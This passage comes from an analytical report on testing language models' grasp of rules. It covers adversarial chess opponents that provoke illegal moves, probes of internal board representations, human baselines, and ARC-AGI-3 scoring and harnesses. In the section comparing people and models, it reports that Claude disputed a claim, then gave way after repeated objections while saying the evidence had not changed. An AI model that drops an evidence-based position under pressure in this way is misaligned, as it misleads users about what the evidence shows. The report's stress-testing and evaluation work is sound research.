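The headline figures of 17%, 67% and 97% include every kind of invalid reply, not only illegal moves. Declaring the game over too early is also a mistake about the rules, but a different one from moving a pinned piece. The last two columns don't add up to the total, leaving about 42 percentage points unexplained against random moves. Some of these failures may be format errors, because the researchers' list of error types includes replies that aren't moves in the required notation.

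The opponent must be finding situations that the model handles far worse than usual, because ordinary errors adding up over a game can't explain the 97%. If errors were independent, a legal-move rate of 99.86% would lead to an illegal move in only about 9% of games with 70 replies.

These percentages measure different things. Tests on games like those a model will actually play show how often it is likely to fail in normal use. The adversarial figure estimates how often it fails when an opponent is trying to get it to make an illegal move, which most chess players don't do. That figure matters if users might try to break a system, or if a developer claims that a model has learned the rules completely.

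A failed search also proves little, because the opponent may be weak. One opponent always chose the move to which the model gave the lowest probability, as in one kind of detour in Vafa and colleagues' taxi study. It provoked an invalid reply in 52% of games, less often than random moves did, so a tester who tried only this opponent would have underestimated the problem.

The length of the games also affects the results. The researchers trained another model on the same ten million games to give all legal moves equal probability. It made an invalid reply in 90% of the games in which it chose White's moves, compared with 17% for the original model. But its games lasted an average of 126 moves after the opening, compared with 47 for the original, and models trained this way tended to break down once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. A tester should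 therefore report both how many games contain a failure and when the failures happen.

This method needs no probability cut-off, because it evaluates only the reply the model gives. It also works in domains whose rules are too complicated for the compression and distinction measures, which assume a finite number of states. However, it checks only whether the model avoids illegal actions. A model that produced one legal move in every position would pass, even if it couldn't identify any of the other legal moves.

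### Comparing the moves that two boards allow

A tester can also ask a chat model to write out the board after a list of moves. Counting correct squares can be a misleading way to score the answer, because some mistakes matter far more than others. A board missing only a king has 63 of 64 squares right, but no normal game could continue from it.

In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) compare the moves allowed on the predicted board with those allowed on the true board. Suppose a model has to write out the position from the beginning of this report, where White's bishop pins the knight on c6, and it puts Black's d6 pawn back on d7. It gets 62 of the 64 squares (97%) right, but on its board the knight is free to move and Black's bishop on c8 is stuck. The predicted board allows 31 moves and the true board allows 28, but only 20 moves, written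 in UCI notation, are the same. So 65% of the moves allowed on the predicted board are legal on the true board, and the predicted board allows 71% of the true board's legal moves.

Harang and colleagues look several moves ahead in the same way. Their precision score, *p<sub>m</sub>*, is the chance that a random sequence of *m* moves that is legal from the predicted board is also legal from the true one. If 65% of moves were legal on the true board at every step, *p*<sub>4</sub> would be 0.65<sup>4</sup>, about 0.18. Their recall score is the chance that a random sequence legal from the true board is also legal from the predicted one.

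GPT-4o received the first 5 to 50 moves of 10,000 Lichess games and had to give the resulting position in FEN. The average *p*<sub>4</sub> fell from about 0.6 for the shortest move sequences to 0.015 for the longest. We would expect a value of 0.015 if only about 35% of moves were right at each step.

The paper also states that the chance of a legal next move stayed close to 100%, but it gives no separate figures for this. That claim is hard to reconcile with a *p*<sub>4</sub> of 0.015 if both describe the predicted board. If the first move was nearly always legal, the following ones would have to fail about three times in four. The claim might instead refer to moves that GPT-4o proposed itself, which would fit the general pattern that a model can propose legal next moves despite a poor grasp of the position.

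An average can hide what kind of mistakes the model makes. A score of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the boards were perfect and the rest useless, or that nearly all of them had a small error, so the tester should also report the share of boards that were exactly right. A bad board doesn't prove that the model lost track of the game, because the model may have had trouble writing FEN. Harang and colleagues acknowledge that the results can change substantially depending on the wording of the prompt and whether the model may reason first.

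### Reading the board from inside the model

The tests above use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also look for a *world model*, a representation inside the model of a domain's states and how actions change them. They usually train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the state from the model's *activations*, the numbers the network calculates while producing an answer.

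Li and colleagues trained probes to predict, from a model's activations, whether each square of an Othello board was empty, black or white. For the model trained on random games, their best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. Probes of an untrained network got about a quarter wrong, so training had put information about the board into the activations. Simpler probes, which could only compute weighted sums of the activations, still got at least 20% of squares wrong.

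The simple probes failed because they were trained to predict whether a disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained them to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the probes' accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. A probe may therefore fail only because the tester described the state differently from how the model represents it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello test on seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that these also learned the board.

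A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the state, but not that the model uses this information to choose its actions. In Vafa and colleagues' taxi study, a probe identified the current intersection correctly at least 91% of the time, even in the models that usually failed after a single detour.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Researchers can test whether a model uses its internal board by changing that board and checking whether the model's moves change too. Li and colleagues adjusted the Othello model's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the model continue. They compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both missing and extra moves as errors. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the adjustment, since they matched the original board,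 and 0.12 with it.

They repeated this on boards that no legal game could reach, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the right moves for boards that never occur. Nanda and colleagues got almost the same result on ordinary boards more simply, by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations for the disc they wanted to flip. These results are strong evidence that the Othello model used the board the probes found.

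But the model may not have relied on that board alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often worked out all the legal moves before the stage of its calculation at which the full board could be read. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal moves, so a shortcut could often work. Changing the internal board late in the game still changed the model's moves, which suggests that it used both the board and a shortcut.

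The results for chess suggest the opposite. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* concludes that in most of the models it tested, the board that the probes read had no causal role in choosing moves. In one test, an opponent chose moves that would make the probe as wrong as possible. If the model relied on the same board as the probe, its illegal moves should often have been legal on the probe's mistaken board. For the model trained on ten million random games, only 14% were. In the other 86% of cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the illegal move.

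The researchers also trained some models to both predict moves and report the board. Those trained on ten million random games reported the board almost perfectly, but this did not make them follow it when predicting moves. The opponent that looked for illegal replies still succeeded in 98% of games.

This evidence is less direct than the Othello experiments because it doesn't come from changing the internal board and observing the moves. The probes also read only the network's last layer, so they could miss a board that the model used only in earlier layers. In the models trained on the fewest games, up to about half of the illegal moves did fit the probe's board. The results are a good reason not to treat a probe's accuracy as a measure of whether a model follows the rules, but they don't show whether these models use a board at all.

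Small general language models can show a similar gap. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play noughts and crosses, then gave them boards that no legal game could produce. Probes perfectly separated these boards from legal ones at every layer tested, but the models still suggested moves as if the boards were legal.

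This is weak evidence that the models couldn't use the information. Nobody had trained them to object to an impossible board, so playing on was a reasonable response, and Nagar and Tan present the result only as an illustration. Many impossible boards also have the wrong number of noughts or crosses, which a probe can detect without any information about how games proceed. A fairer test would tell the model to flag impossible boards. If it still played on, that would be much better evidence that it couldn't use the information.

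Nagar and Tan also looked for the activations that determined a move. They took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied activations from the model's run on one board into its run on the other. When they copied at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 when they copied nothing and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 made no difference.

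They take this as a sign that the model turns the board into a move in its late layers. But the activations three layers from the end may already contain the chosen move. Copying them would then transfer that move regardless of how the model had reached it. Changing a single square, as in the Othello experiments, would distinguish between these possibilities because the model would have to work out a new move.

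## Giving people and models the same test

Writers often judge a model's illegal moves by how they think people would do. *ChessBench*, the July 2026 commentary discussed earlier, gives a baseline of about 1.0 for any person who has learned the rules, "child or adult, any skill level", but cites no measurement. In *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, jonathan (2026), the blogger who posted the commentary, reports that the AI model Claude wrote it after first disputing the claim that language models play chess worse than a competent person. Claude gave way after repeated objections and commented that the evidence had not changed, but nobody in the exchange had counted people's illegal moves.

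### A baseline that nobody measured

The assumed figure is harder to reach than it looks, because the coherence score multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal one. Suppose a beginner makes one illegal move in every ten games of 40 moves. Then 399 of 400 moves are legal and nine of ten games have no illegal move, so the score is 0.9975 × 0.9, or about 0.90. That is between the commentary's scores for GPT-5.5 (0.890) and GPT-5.4 (0.915). To reach 0.99, the beginner could make an illegal move in only about one game in 100. Whether those models were worse than beginners therefore depends on how often beginners make illegal moves.

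Pleiss and colleagues also assumed that someone who knows the rules shouldn't make more illegal moves on a strange board. They compared the models with random play and with Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program given two seconds per position, but not with people.

A benchmark's official answers can differ widely from the answers people give. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, each question with one official answer. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. When they had to judge whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

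Most of those questions were about humour, morals or social life, where the official answer may be wrong. That can't happen when the question is whether a chess move is legal. But one of the nine tests, much like counterfactual tasks, asked people to reason about situations that break the ordinary rules of the world, and agreement on that test was only 73%.

### What is known about people's illegal moves

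There seem to be no published rates of illegal moves for beginners, fast games or blindfold games, in which the players can't see the pieces. The only evidence is anecdotes and studies that counted something else.

For beginners, the closest study is by Miranda, Arana and colleagues (2025), who classified 932 errors from 135 games in the under-8 section of the 2022 Spanish championship. They used a chess engine to identify errors by how much each move worsened the player's position. The categories include missed checkmates and undefended pieces, but not illegal moves. Mohite (2022), in *Everything about Illegal moves and Irregularities in Chess*, writes that illegal moves are more common than people think, but gives no figures.

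In fast chess games, even elite players make illegal moves. Mohite describes a 2019 blitz game in which the grandmaster Vidit Gujrathi made an illegal move that amounted to sacrificing his king. Holowczak (2018), in *Changing the Rules*, recounts a game at the World Blitz Championship in which Magnus Carlsen gave check with a rook. His opponent, Ernesto Inarkiev, ignored the check and gave check with a knight. Carlsen moved his king instead of claiming the win he was entitled to.

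Both errors involved the king's safety. That fits the commentary's claim that people who know the rules don't move one piece through another, but two famous cases can't establish it. People can also have gaps in their knowledge of the rules. Zaragatski's *The 7 most illegal chess moves of all time* describes a game against Anatoly Karpov in which Viktor Korchnoi, one of the best players in the world, had to ask the arbiter whether he could castle.

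The Independent's *Chess* column reported that some blindfold games at a Monaco tournament for twelve of the world's top players had included illegal moves, but it gave no number.

Ordinary game records don't show how often people attempt illegal moves. In a slow tournament game, the players return to the position before the illegal move and continue from there, so the final record includes only legal moves. In fast games, the players don't have to write their moves down. The columnist John Saunders, whose reply appears with Holowczak's article, points out that chess databases won't accept an illegal sequence. Online sites block illegal moves, so the records of millions of Lichess games don't include the attempts.

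Tournament officials could count illegal moves, but some of those moves wouldn't be mistakes. According to Holowczak, the penalties became harsher in 2014 because players were reportedly making illegal moves on purpose, to gain time to think while the arbiter adjusted the clock.

A tester can avoid these problems by showing people positions on a screen that accepts any move, legal or not, and recording the first move they make. The program that sorts a model's illegal moves can then sort people's illegal moves too.

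### What has to match

The table lists the main conditions of a test, examples from the model tests described earlier, and what a matching test for people would involve.

| Condition | Example from a model test | Matching test for people |
|---|---|---|
| What they see | A position in FEN | The same line of text, with no board |
| Time to think | A token limit or a reasoning setting | A time limit, preferably several |
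| Instructions and practice | One written prompt, no worked examples | The same wording, no practice positions |
| Help | Board and legal moves on request | The same information on request |
| Retries | Up to three attempts | The same number, with the same feedback |
| Unreadable answers | Counted as illegal moves | Typed answers, read by the same program |

The first row is hard to match. If people have to read `r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B2p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQK2R`, many will make mistakes they would never make at a board, because few players have practised reading FEN. A language model has probably seen a lot of it. The tester can give people and the model the same text, or use the format each knows best. The second option is usually better for comparing how well they apply the rules, as long as both formats contain the same information, including who may still castle.

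Time has no exact equivalent in tokens. In the test by Pleiss and colleagues, GPT-5 at moderate reasoning averaged roughly 13,000 words on each random-piece position, which would take most people nearly an hour to read, but the model produces them much faster. A tester can handle this by measuring people at several time limits and the model at several reasoning settings. If people stop making illegal moves once they have 30 seconds, and the model still makes them at its highest setting, the difference isn't due to a shortage of time.

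People and models often get different amounts of practice, which can favour either side. People usually get some before an experiment, while a model often gets a single prompt. Someone who has just seen 50 strange boards may handle the next one better because of the practice, or worse because they are tired, while a model normally starts each position afresh. A tester can reduce these differences by giving each person only a few positions, or by putting as many practice positions in the model's prompt as people get.

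The rules of chess are a useful reference for how many retries to allow a model. Pleiss and colleagues scored an illegal move as a lost game because, they wrote, the rules require it. But under the rules Holowczak describes, in force from January 2018, a player's first illegal move only gives the opponent extra time, and a second one loses the game. A person in a tournament therefore gets roughly one retry per game, far fewer than Kolasani and colleagues allowed their models.

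How people enter their answers matters as much as how a program reads the model's answers. If people click on a chessboard that accepts only legal moves, their legal-move rate will be 100% whatever they know. If they type their moves, some will write "take the pawn", which another player would understand but a program would reject.

### Why a move list resembles blindfold chess

A model given only a list of chess moves has to work out where the pieces are, as a blindfold player does. If it is compared with a person who can see the board, a difference in their scores could come from tracking the position or from applying the rules. To compare only how well they apply the rules, testers should give the model the full position.

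Even the best players do worse when they can't see the pieces. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010) analysed the Monaco tournaments in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*. Each pair of grandmasters played one fast game with the pieces in view and one with only an empty board on the screen. The researchers counted blunders, defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the computer's choice, and left out those that didn't affect the result.

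| Years | Blunders per 1,000 moves, pieces in view | Blunders per 1,000 moves, blindfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998 | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| 2002–2007 | 5.84 | 8.42 |

Blindfold play raised the blunder rate by 25% in the earlier period and by 44% in the later one. Blunders here are bad moves, not illegal ones, and the players were among the best in the world, so the figures don't show how an ordinary player would manage without a board. An earlier study of the 1993–1998 games, by Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst, found no significant difference. Jeremic and colleagues found one for those years only when they counted blunders per move rather than per game.

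A model given a move list can look back at every earlier move, while a blindfold chess player has to remember them. A model with room to reason can also write out the board after each move, which is like letting the player draw a diagram. *Book Excerpt*, from a book on blindfold chess by Eliot Hearst and John Knott, asks whether a blindfold player should be allowed to write anything down, even the names of the opponents. A tester comparing people with a reasoning model has to answer the same question, and should give people pencil and paper if the model may write out the board.

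*Apperception and imagery in blindfold chess* (1998) reports five experiments in which blindfold players recalled the parts of the board that mattered to the game much better than the rest. If this affects their moves, they should make more mistakes with pieces that matter less to the game. Similarly, the small chess models trained on move lists in 2021 gave more illegal answers for pieces chosen at random than for those that real players had moved. A tester who asks models about random pieces should therefore ask people about them too, since the test would be easier for people if they could choose their own moves.

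Tests that begin with random moves may be especially hard for people. According to Jeremic and colleagues, the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma found in 1991 that chess masters couldn't recall positions after random illegal moves. The model tests used random legal moves, which may be somewhat easier to follow. Still, when a model loses track of the pieces after 60 random moves, a master might also have lost track of them.

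### How people cope with unfamiliar boards

The best-known human result on unfamiliar positions comes from a 1973 memory experiment, in which William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed chess players a position and asked them to rebuild it. Masters did far better than beginners when the position came from a real game, but no better when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces as units, and random boards contain few of these. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon corrected this finding, reporting that masters do have a small but reliable advantage on random boards, probably because familiar groups sometimes occur there by chance.

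These results show that human skill also depends on familiarity, but they don't predict illegal moves by someone who can see the board and so doesn't have to remember where the pieces are. The results matter much more for tests that supply only a move list, because a player who can't remember the position can't check a move against it.

A later brain-imaging study, *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess*, measured players' accuracy on pictures of normal and random boards. Experts scored 98% on normal boards and 89% on random ones, while less skilled players scored 84% and 86%. So the experts' error rate was about five and a half times as high on random boards (11% against 2%), while the less skilled players' was slightly lower. The experts generalised much worse by the kind of ratio Pleiss and colleagues used for models, even though they were at least as accurate on both kinds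 of board. The study had about twenty players and its task didn't test the rules, but the result is a good reason not to read a large ratio as a lack of understanding.

*Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (Reingold and Sheridan, 2023) comes closer to testing the rules. Reingold and Sheridan recruited 18 experts and 24 novices who knew the rules but had never played in a rated tournament. On each trial, players saw six boards of 16 squares, each with a king and two possible attackers, and had to find the one where both attackers gave check. Half the trials used the usual chess symbols and half used letters, such as B for bishop.

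| Group | Errors, symbols | Errors, letters | Time, symbols | Time, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.6% | 0.7% | 3.6 s | 4.8 s |
| Novices | 0.5% | 0.8% | 4.9 s | 5.5 s |

The unfamiliar notation slowed both groups, especially the experts, but had no clear effect on accuracy. This gives some support to the idea that people who know the rules can apply them to an unfamiliar display if they take longer. It also suggests that a strict time limit could cause them to make errors. GPT-5 was somewhat similar, in that it made no illegal moves on the random-move boards when it used more reasoning.

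An error rate below 1% on this task doesn't mean that novices would make illegal moves less than 1% of the time. The boards held only three pieces, a guess would be right one time in six, and the players had 96 practice trials. Most importantly, they only had to recognise attacks that were already there. To see that the pinned knight on c6 can't move in the earlier position, a player has to imagine the board without it and notice an attack that doesn't exist yet. In a full game, the player has to do this for every move they choose, with up to 32 pieces on the board.

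Even an error rate this low would be noticeable over a whole game. If people made illegal moves 0.7% of the time and the errors were independent, about a quarter of their 40-move games would contain one (1 − 0.993<sup>40</sup>). Experience suggests that adults who know the game do better than that, but no one seems to have measured how much better.

### When the opponents lose something too

A rating against human opponents can hide a model's weakness if the opponents share it. Mészáros and colleagues had their chess model play both standard chess and Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions. In their tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, the model came third of six in standard chess, with 61% of the possible points, and fifth in Chess960, with 36%. But against human opponents on the website Lichess, its rating was 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960, a difference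 well within the margin of error.

The researchers suggest that people also play worse in Chess960. Human players rely on memorized openings, which are useless when the pieces start elsewhere. Stockfish searches for good moves in the same way in both games. Suppose the change weakens both the model and its human opponents by 200 rating points. The model would win as often as before, so its rating wouldn't change.

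This could well be right, but the Lichess games are poor evidence for it, because the opponents in the two games were so different.

| Lichess games | Standard | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 100 | 100 |
| Played against people | 14% | 57% |
| Average rating of opponents | 1572 | 2041 |
| Share of points won | 44.5% | 30% |
| Model's rating | 1550 | 1571 |
| Share of Lichess players below the model | 48.5% | 42.9% |

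Most of the standard games were against other programs, so the standard rating is weak evidence of how the model compares with people. The standard and Chess960 ratings also come from separate groups of players, and a rating only shows where a player stands within a group. The model ranked lower among Chess960 players than among standard players, even though its Chess960 rating was higher.

The Chess960 rating also doesn't fit well with the game results it is based on. By the usual formula, a player rated 1571 would win about 6% of the points against opponents all rated 2041, but the model won 30%. Its opponents may have varied widely in strength, so that it beat some easily and had no chance against others, or its rating may not have settled after 100 games.

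The engine tournament is more informative because the model faced the same five opponents in standard chess and Chess960. But it didn't test how the model plays openings, because the standard games began from known openings and Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games. The model's drop in Chess960 must have come from later positions, which were presumably still less familiar than those in standard chess.

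To test the explanation, a tester could have the same people play both games and measure everyone's centipawn loss. If people lost 20 centipawns more per move in Chess960 and the model lost 25 more, people would share most of the model's drop. If people's loss hardly changed, the drop would be specific to the model.

### Ability, performance and help

The obvious explanation for Inarkiev leaving his king in check is that he was in a hurry, and nobody concluded that he didn't know what a check was. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone urged people comparing humans with machines to make the same distinction between *competence*, what a system can do, and *performance*, what it does on a particular test. As Ying and colleagues summarise the argument, performance can be a poor guide to competence when the test treats people and machines differently.

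Andrew Lampinen showed in 2024 how much carefully matched conditions matter when comparing people with models. A matched test of chess rules would also give both the same practice. If people see ten worked positions before they start and the model sees none, people may score higher only because the examples helped them. Worked examples can make a large difference, as they did to GPT-4's results in base nine.

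Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank made the related point in the same year that *side demands*, the things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure, can hide what a model is able to do. Pleiss and colleagues asked for a move in two notations and a short justification, all in a fixed computer format. GPT-5 at minimal reasoning made fewer illegal moves in one notation than in the other, so at least some of its apparent trouble with the rules depended on how it had to write the answer. People face side demands too, such as reading FEN, but the same demand may be harder or easier for them than for a model.

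The main reply is that users get only the model's performance. Someone who asks a model for chess advice won't supply worked examples or rewrite the board in a more convenient form. A system that applies a rule only with help is less reliable in use than one that applies it unaided, even if both have the ability in some sense. For example, *ChessBench* reports that Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time on its own and 73% of the time when given a list of the legal moves.

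The same figures are much weaker evidence for the commentary's conclusion that working out the legal moves was a major point of failure. The list removes that work, yet 27% of the moves made with it were still illegal. Something else must have gone wrong in those cases, such as a failure to follow the instructions, and it may also have caused some of the failures without the list. The 8% is also surprisingly low, since Claude Opus 4.6 made legal moves 28% of the time even on the random-piece boards, with unfinished answers counted against it. The commentary doesn't say which version of Claude Opus produced its figures or how many moves they cover.

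People also rely on help that they seldom notice. Most chess players would soon make illegal moves without a board, but nobody takes that as proof that they don't understand chess. With a board, players still have to apply the rules themselves, but a list of legal moves does that for them. A tester who wants to know whether a model can follow the rules can therefore give it a clear board, enough room to reason and a simple way to answer, but not the list. A tester who wants to know whether an AI chess tutor will recommend illegal moves should test it with whatever the finished product uses, including any rules checker.

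## Choosing which people to compare with and how to score the gap

Even when people and a model take a test under the same conditions, the result depends on which people take it and how the tester scores them. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, shows how much these choices matter. The first published scores were 100% for people and below 1% for every model. By November, a model had also scored 100%, but its score didn't mean the same thing as the people's score.

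### Games without instructions

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In the game BP35, for example, the left key moves the player one cell to the left unless a solid block is in the way. When gravity points upwards, the player rises if the cell above is clear. Clicking on a green support removes it. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) listed these rules and recorded people thinking aloud as they worked them out. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, but gave up the idea after trying it.

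The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so memorised facts help little. Players need only basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and things that pursue goals. They must also discover the rules of each game, whereas the rules stayed the same in the strange chess positions described earlier. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private because developers can study the 25 public ones.

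### How the foundation chose the games

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game, all for the first time. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. Otherwise, its developer had to revise it.

The claim that people can solve 100% of the games follows from this rule, and it would be true even if most people failed most of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the public games, including these five.

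| Game | Levels | Players | Finished every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| R11L | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| TU93 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| LS20 | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| FT09 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| BP35 | 9 | 14 | 2 |

Across all 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The average is 45% if each game counts equally. The private games are harder by design, so people probably finished a smaller share of attempts on those.

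With so few players, the result for any one game is also very uncertain. Two successes in 14 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 43%. The number of players who finished doesn't show how close the others came. For example, at least six of the 14 people who played BP35 completed eight of its nine levels.

A game can also pass the selection test by luck. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* raised this problem with the previous version of the benchmark, which had a similar rule. If only one person in ten can finish a game, there is about a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it. The game would then appear to have a success rate of 20% or more. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the games with one group of people and measuring human performance with another.

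Payment may have affected the results too. Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that fixed-length sessions reward people for abandoning hard tasks quickly. In the ARC-AGI-3 sessions, half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had 20 minutes before staff asked them to finish. Some players might have succeeded if they had kept trying. But the researchers excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, which probably raised the success rate.

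### What the 100% and the 1% measured

The models' scores depended on how many actions they took, as well as on how many levels they completed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring at launch. For each completed level, the score was

level score = (reference player's actions / model's actions)<sup>2</sup>

with a maximum of 100%. The reference player was the second-best of about ten first-time players. If that person took 10 actions, a model that took 20 scored 25%, and one that took 100 scored 1%. Only actions in the game counted, so a model could think for as long as it liked between them.

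Level 2 counted twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A model that matched the reference player on the first three levels of BP35 and then got stuck would score 6/45, or 13%, for the game.

Suppose ten people try a level and six complete it. The table gives their scores under the March rules and under the current rules, which use a different reference player and a maximum of 115%.

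| Player | Actions | March rules | Current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100% | 115% |
| 2 | 10 | 100% | 115% |
| 3 | 14 | 51% | 115% |
| 4 | 16 | 39% | 100% |
| 5 | 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 6 | 25 | 16% | 41% |
| 7 to 10 | Not completed | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 33% | 55% |

The level counts as solvable by people, but the average person scores 33% under the March rules. The comparison "Humans 100%, models under 1%" set the share of games that at least two people could finish against a measure of how efficiently one model played. Other people's failures didn't lower the human figure, but every failure and wasted action lowered the model's.

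A fairer comparison still shows a large gap in March. The foundation stopped a model once it had taken five times as many actions as the reference player, so every level a model completed earned at least 4%. The highest score in the April version of *ARC-AGI-3* was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. That model therefore completed at most 12.5% of the levels (0.50/4), with later levels counted more heavily, as they are in the score.

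The same calculation is possible for people in the five public games that had exactly ten players, because the published results show how far each player got. With the same weights, these players completed an average of 67% of the levels, compared with at most 12.5% for the models. The models played harder games, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is too large to come from the scoring formula.

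### The case against the scoring and the case for it

In *momom2's shortform*, the critic momom2 called the headline comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their statistics to get a striking result. The critic complains that the foundation never gave an average human score, which momom2 estimates from the published graphs at between 40% and 80%. The critic also argues that squaring the ratio and giving later levels more weight make the score informative only for models already close to human performance.

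The designers squared the score to penalise models that try actions blindly until something works. Without squaring, a model that took twice as many actions as the reference player would score 50%, which they thought too generous. They chose the second-best player as the reference so that the standard would reflect competent play rather than one exceptional run. They gave early levels less weight because a player can sometimes complete them by chance.

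These are sensible reasons for choosing a score to rank models, but they don't justify comparing that score with a solvability figure for people. Squaring can also change the ranking. Suppose one model completes every level with twice the reference number of actions, while another matches the reference player on half of the levels by weight and fails the rest. Both score 50% without squaring, but squaring lowers the first model's score to 25% and leaves the second's at 50%, even though only the first can finish the games. Reporting the share of levels completed and the number of actions separately would avoid this problem.

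The critics also objected that the foundation tested models without a specialised *harness*, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers. The foundation replied that a harness can contain its designers' own solutions. In a variant of the public game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In BP35, the model scored 0% with or without that harness. These results are good evidence that the harness didn't help with every game, but they don't show that models should have to play without a general way to remember what they have done.

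### Changing the reference player

In April, ARC Prize changed the reference for each level from the second-best player to the median of the players who completed it. It had found at least one level where players had to make an early choice without enough information to know which option was better. Players who chose wrong could no longer finish in the fewest possible actions. When scores were compared with one of the best runs, luck in that choice could decide much of a player's score.

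The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, a player who fell short of the reference on one level would score less than 100% overall, even if they easily beat it on every other level.

When the number of players is even, ARC Prize's rules use the slower of the two middle players as the median. In the example above, the reference therefore rises from 10 actions to 16. A model that took 20 actions would then score 64% instead of 25% for the same play.

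But the new reference isn't a typical player, because only people who completed the level are counted. Only two of BP35's 14 players completed its last level. The slower of those two is the new reference, and was already the reference under the old rule as the second-best player. In five of the 25 public games, at most three people finished, so the reference for the last and most heavily weighted level did not change. This may help explain why ARC Prize reported that the new rules raised scores by only half a percentage point.

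A more complete description of how people did on the last level of BP35 would give both the share who completed it (14%) and the median number of actions they took.

### How models compare now

The March scores no longer describe the best models. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same 55 private games. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with the *Provider Adapter* harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

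The table includes later models and figures from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, which describes the results the foundation announced on 4 December.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The OpenAI and Google models got their highest scores with the adapter. ARC Prize's list of results doesn't name the harness for Fable's 97.7%.

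A comparison between models is misleading if the models ran in different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the improvement was still large but much smaller than those reports suggested. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that OpenAI had already tripled Sol's score in July by letting it keep its reasoning and condense its history.

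The adapter is arguably the fairer choice for a comparison with people, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting took fewer actions than the reference player on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected models to need more actions than people even when they could solve the games. This result is strong evidence that Astra could learn these games from very little experience of them. The reference leaves out people who failed, so the typical tester did worse than the reference player.

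Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness may also have beaten the average person's score, although it looks like about two-thirds of human performance. In the five public games with complete results, the average player could have scored at most 67% under the current rules, even with perfect efficiency on every completed level. The private games are harder, so the average player's score there is probably lower.

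The result could look very different if the foundation counted resources other than actions. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. People cost about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Action counts measure how much experience a player needs, but not how much computing or money it takes to learn from that experience.

A model can score 100% without matching the reference player on every level, because extra credit on some levels can make up for weaker play on others. In a game with five levels, a model that earned the maximum 115% on each of the first four could take about 20% more actions than the reference player on the last and still score 100%.

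### Choosing and describing the people

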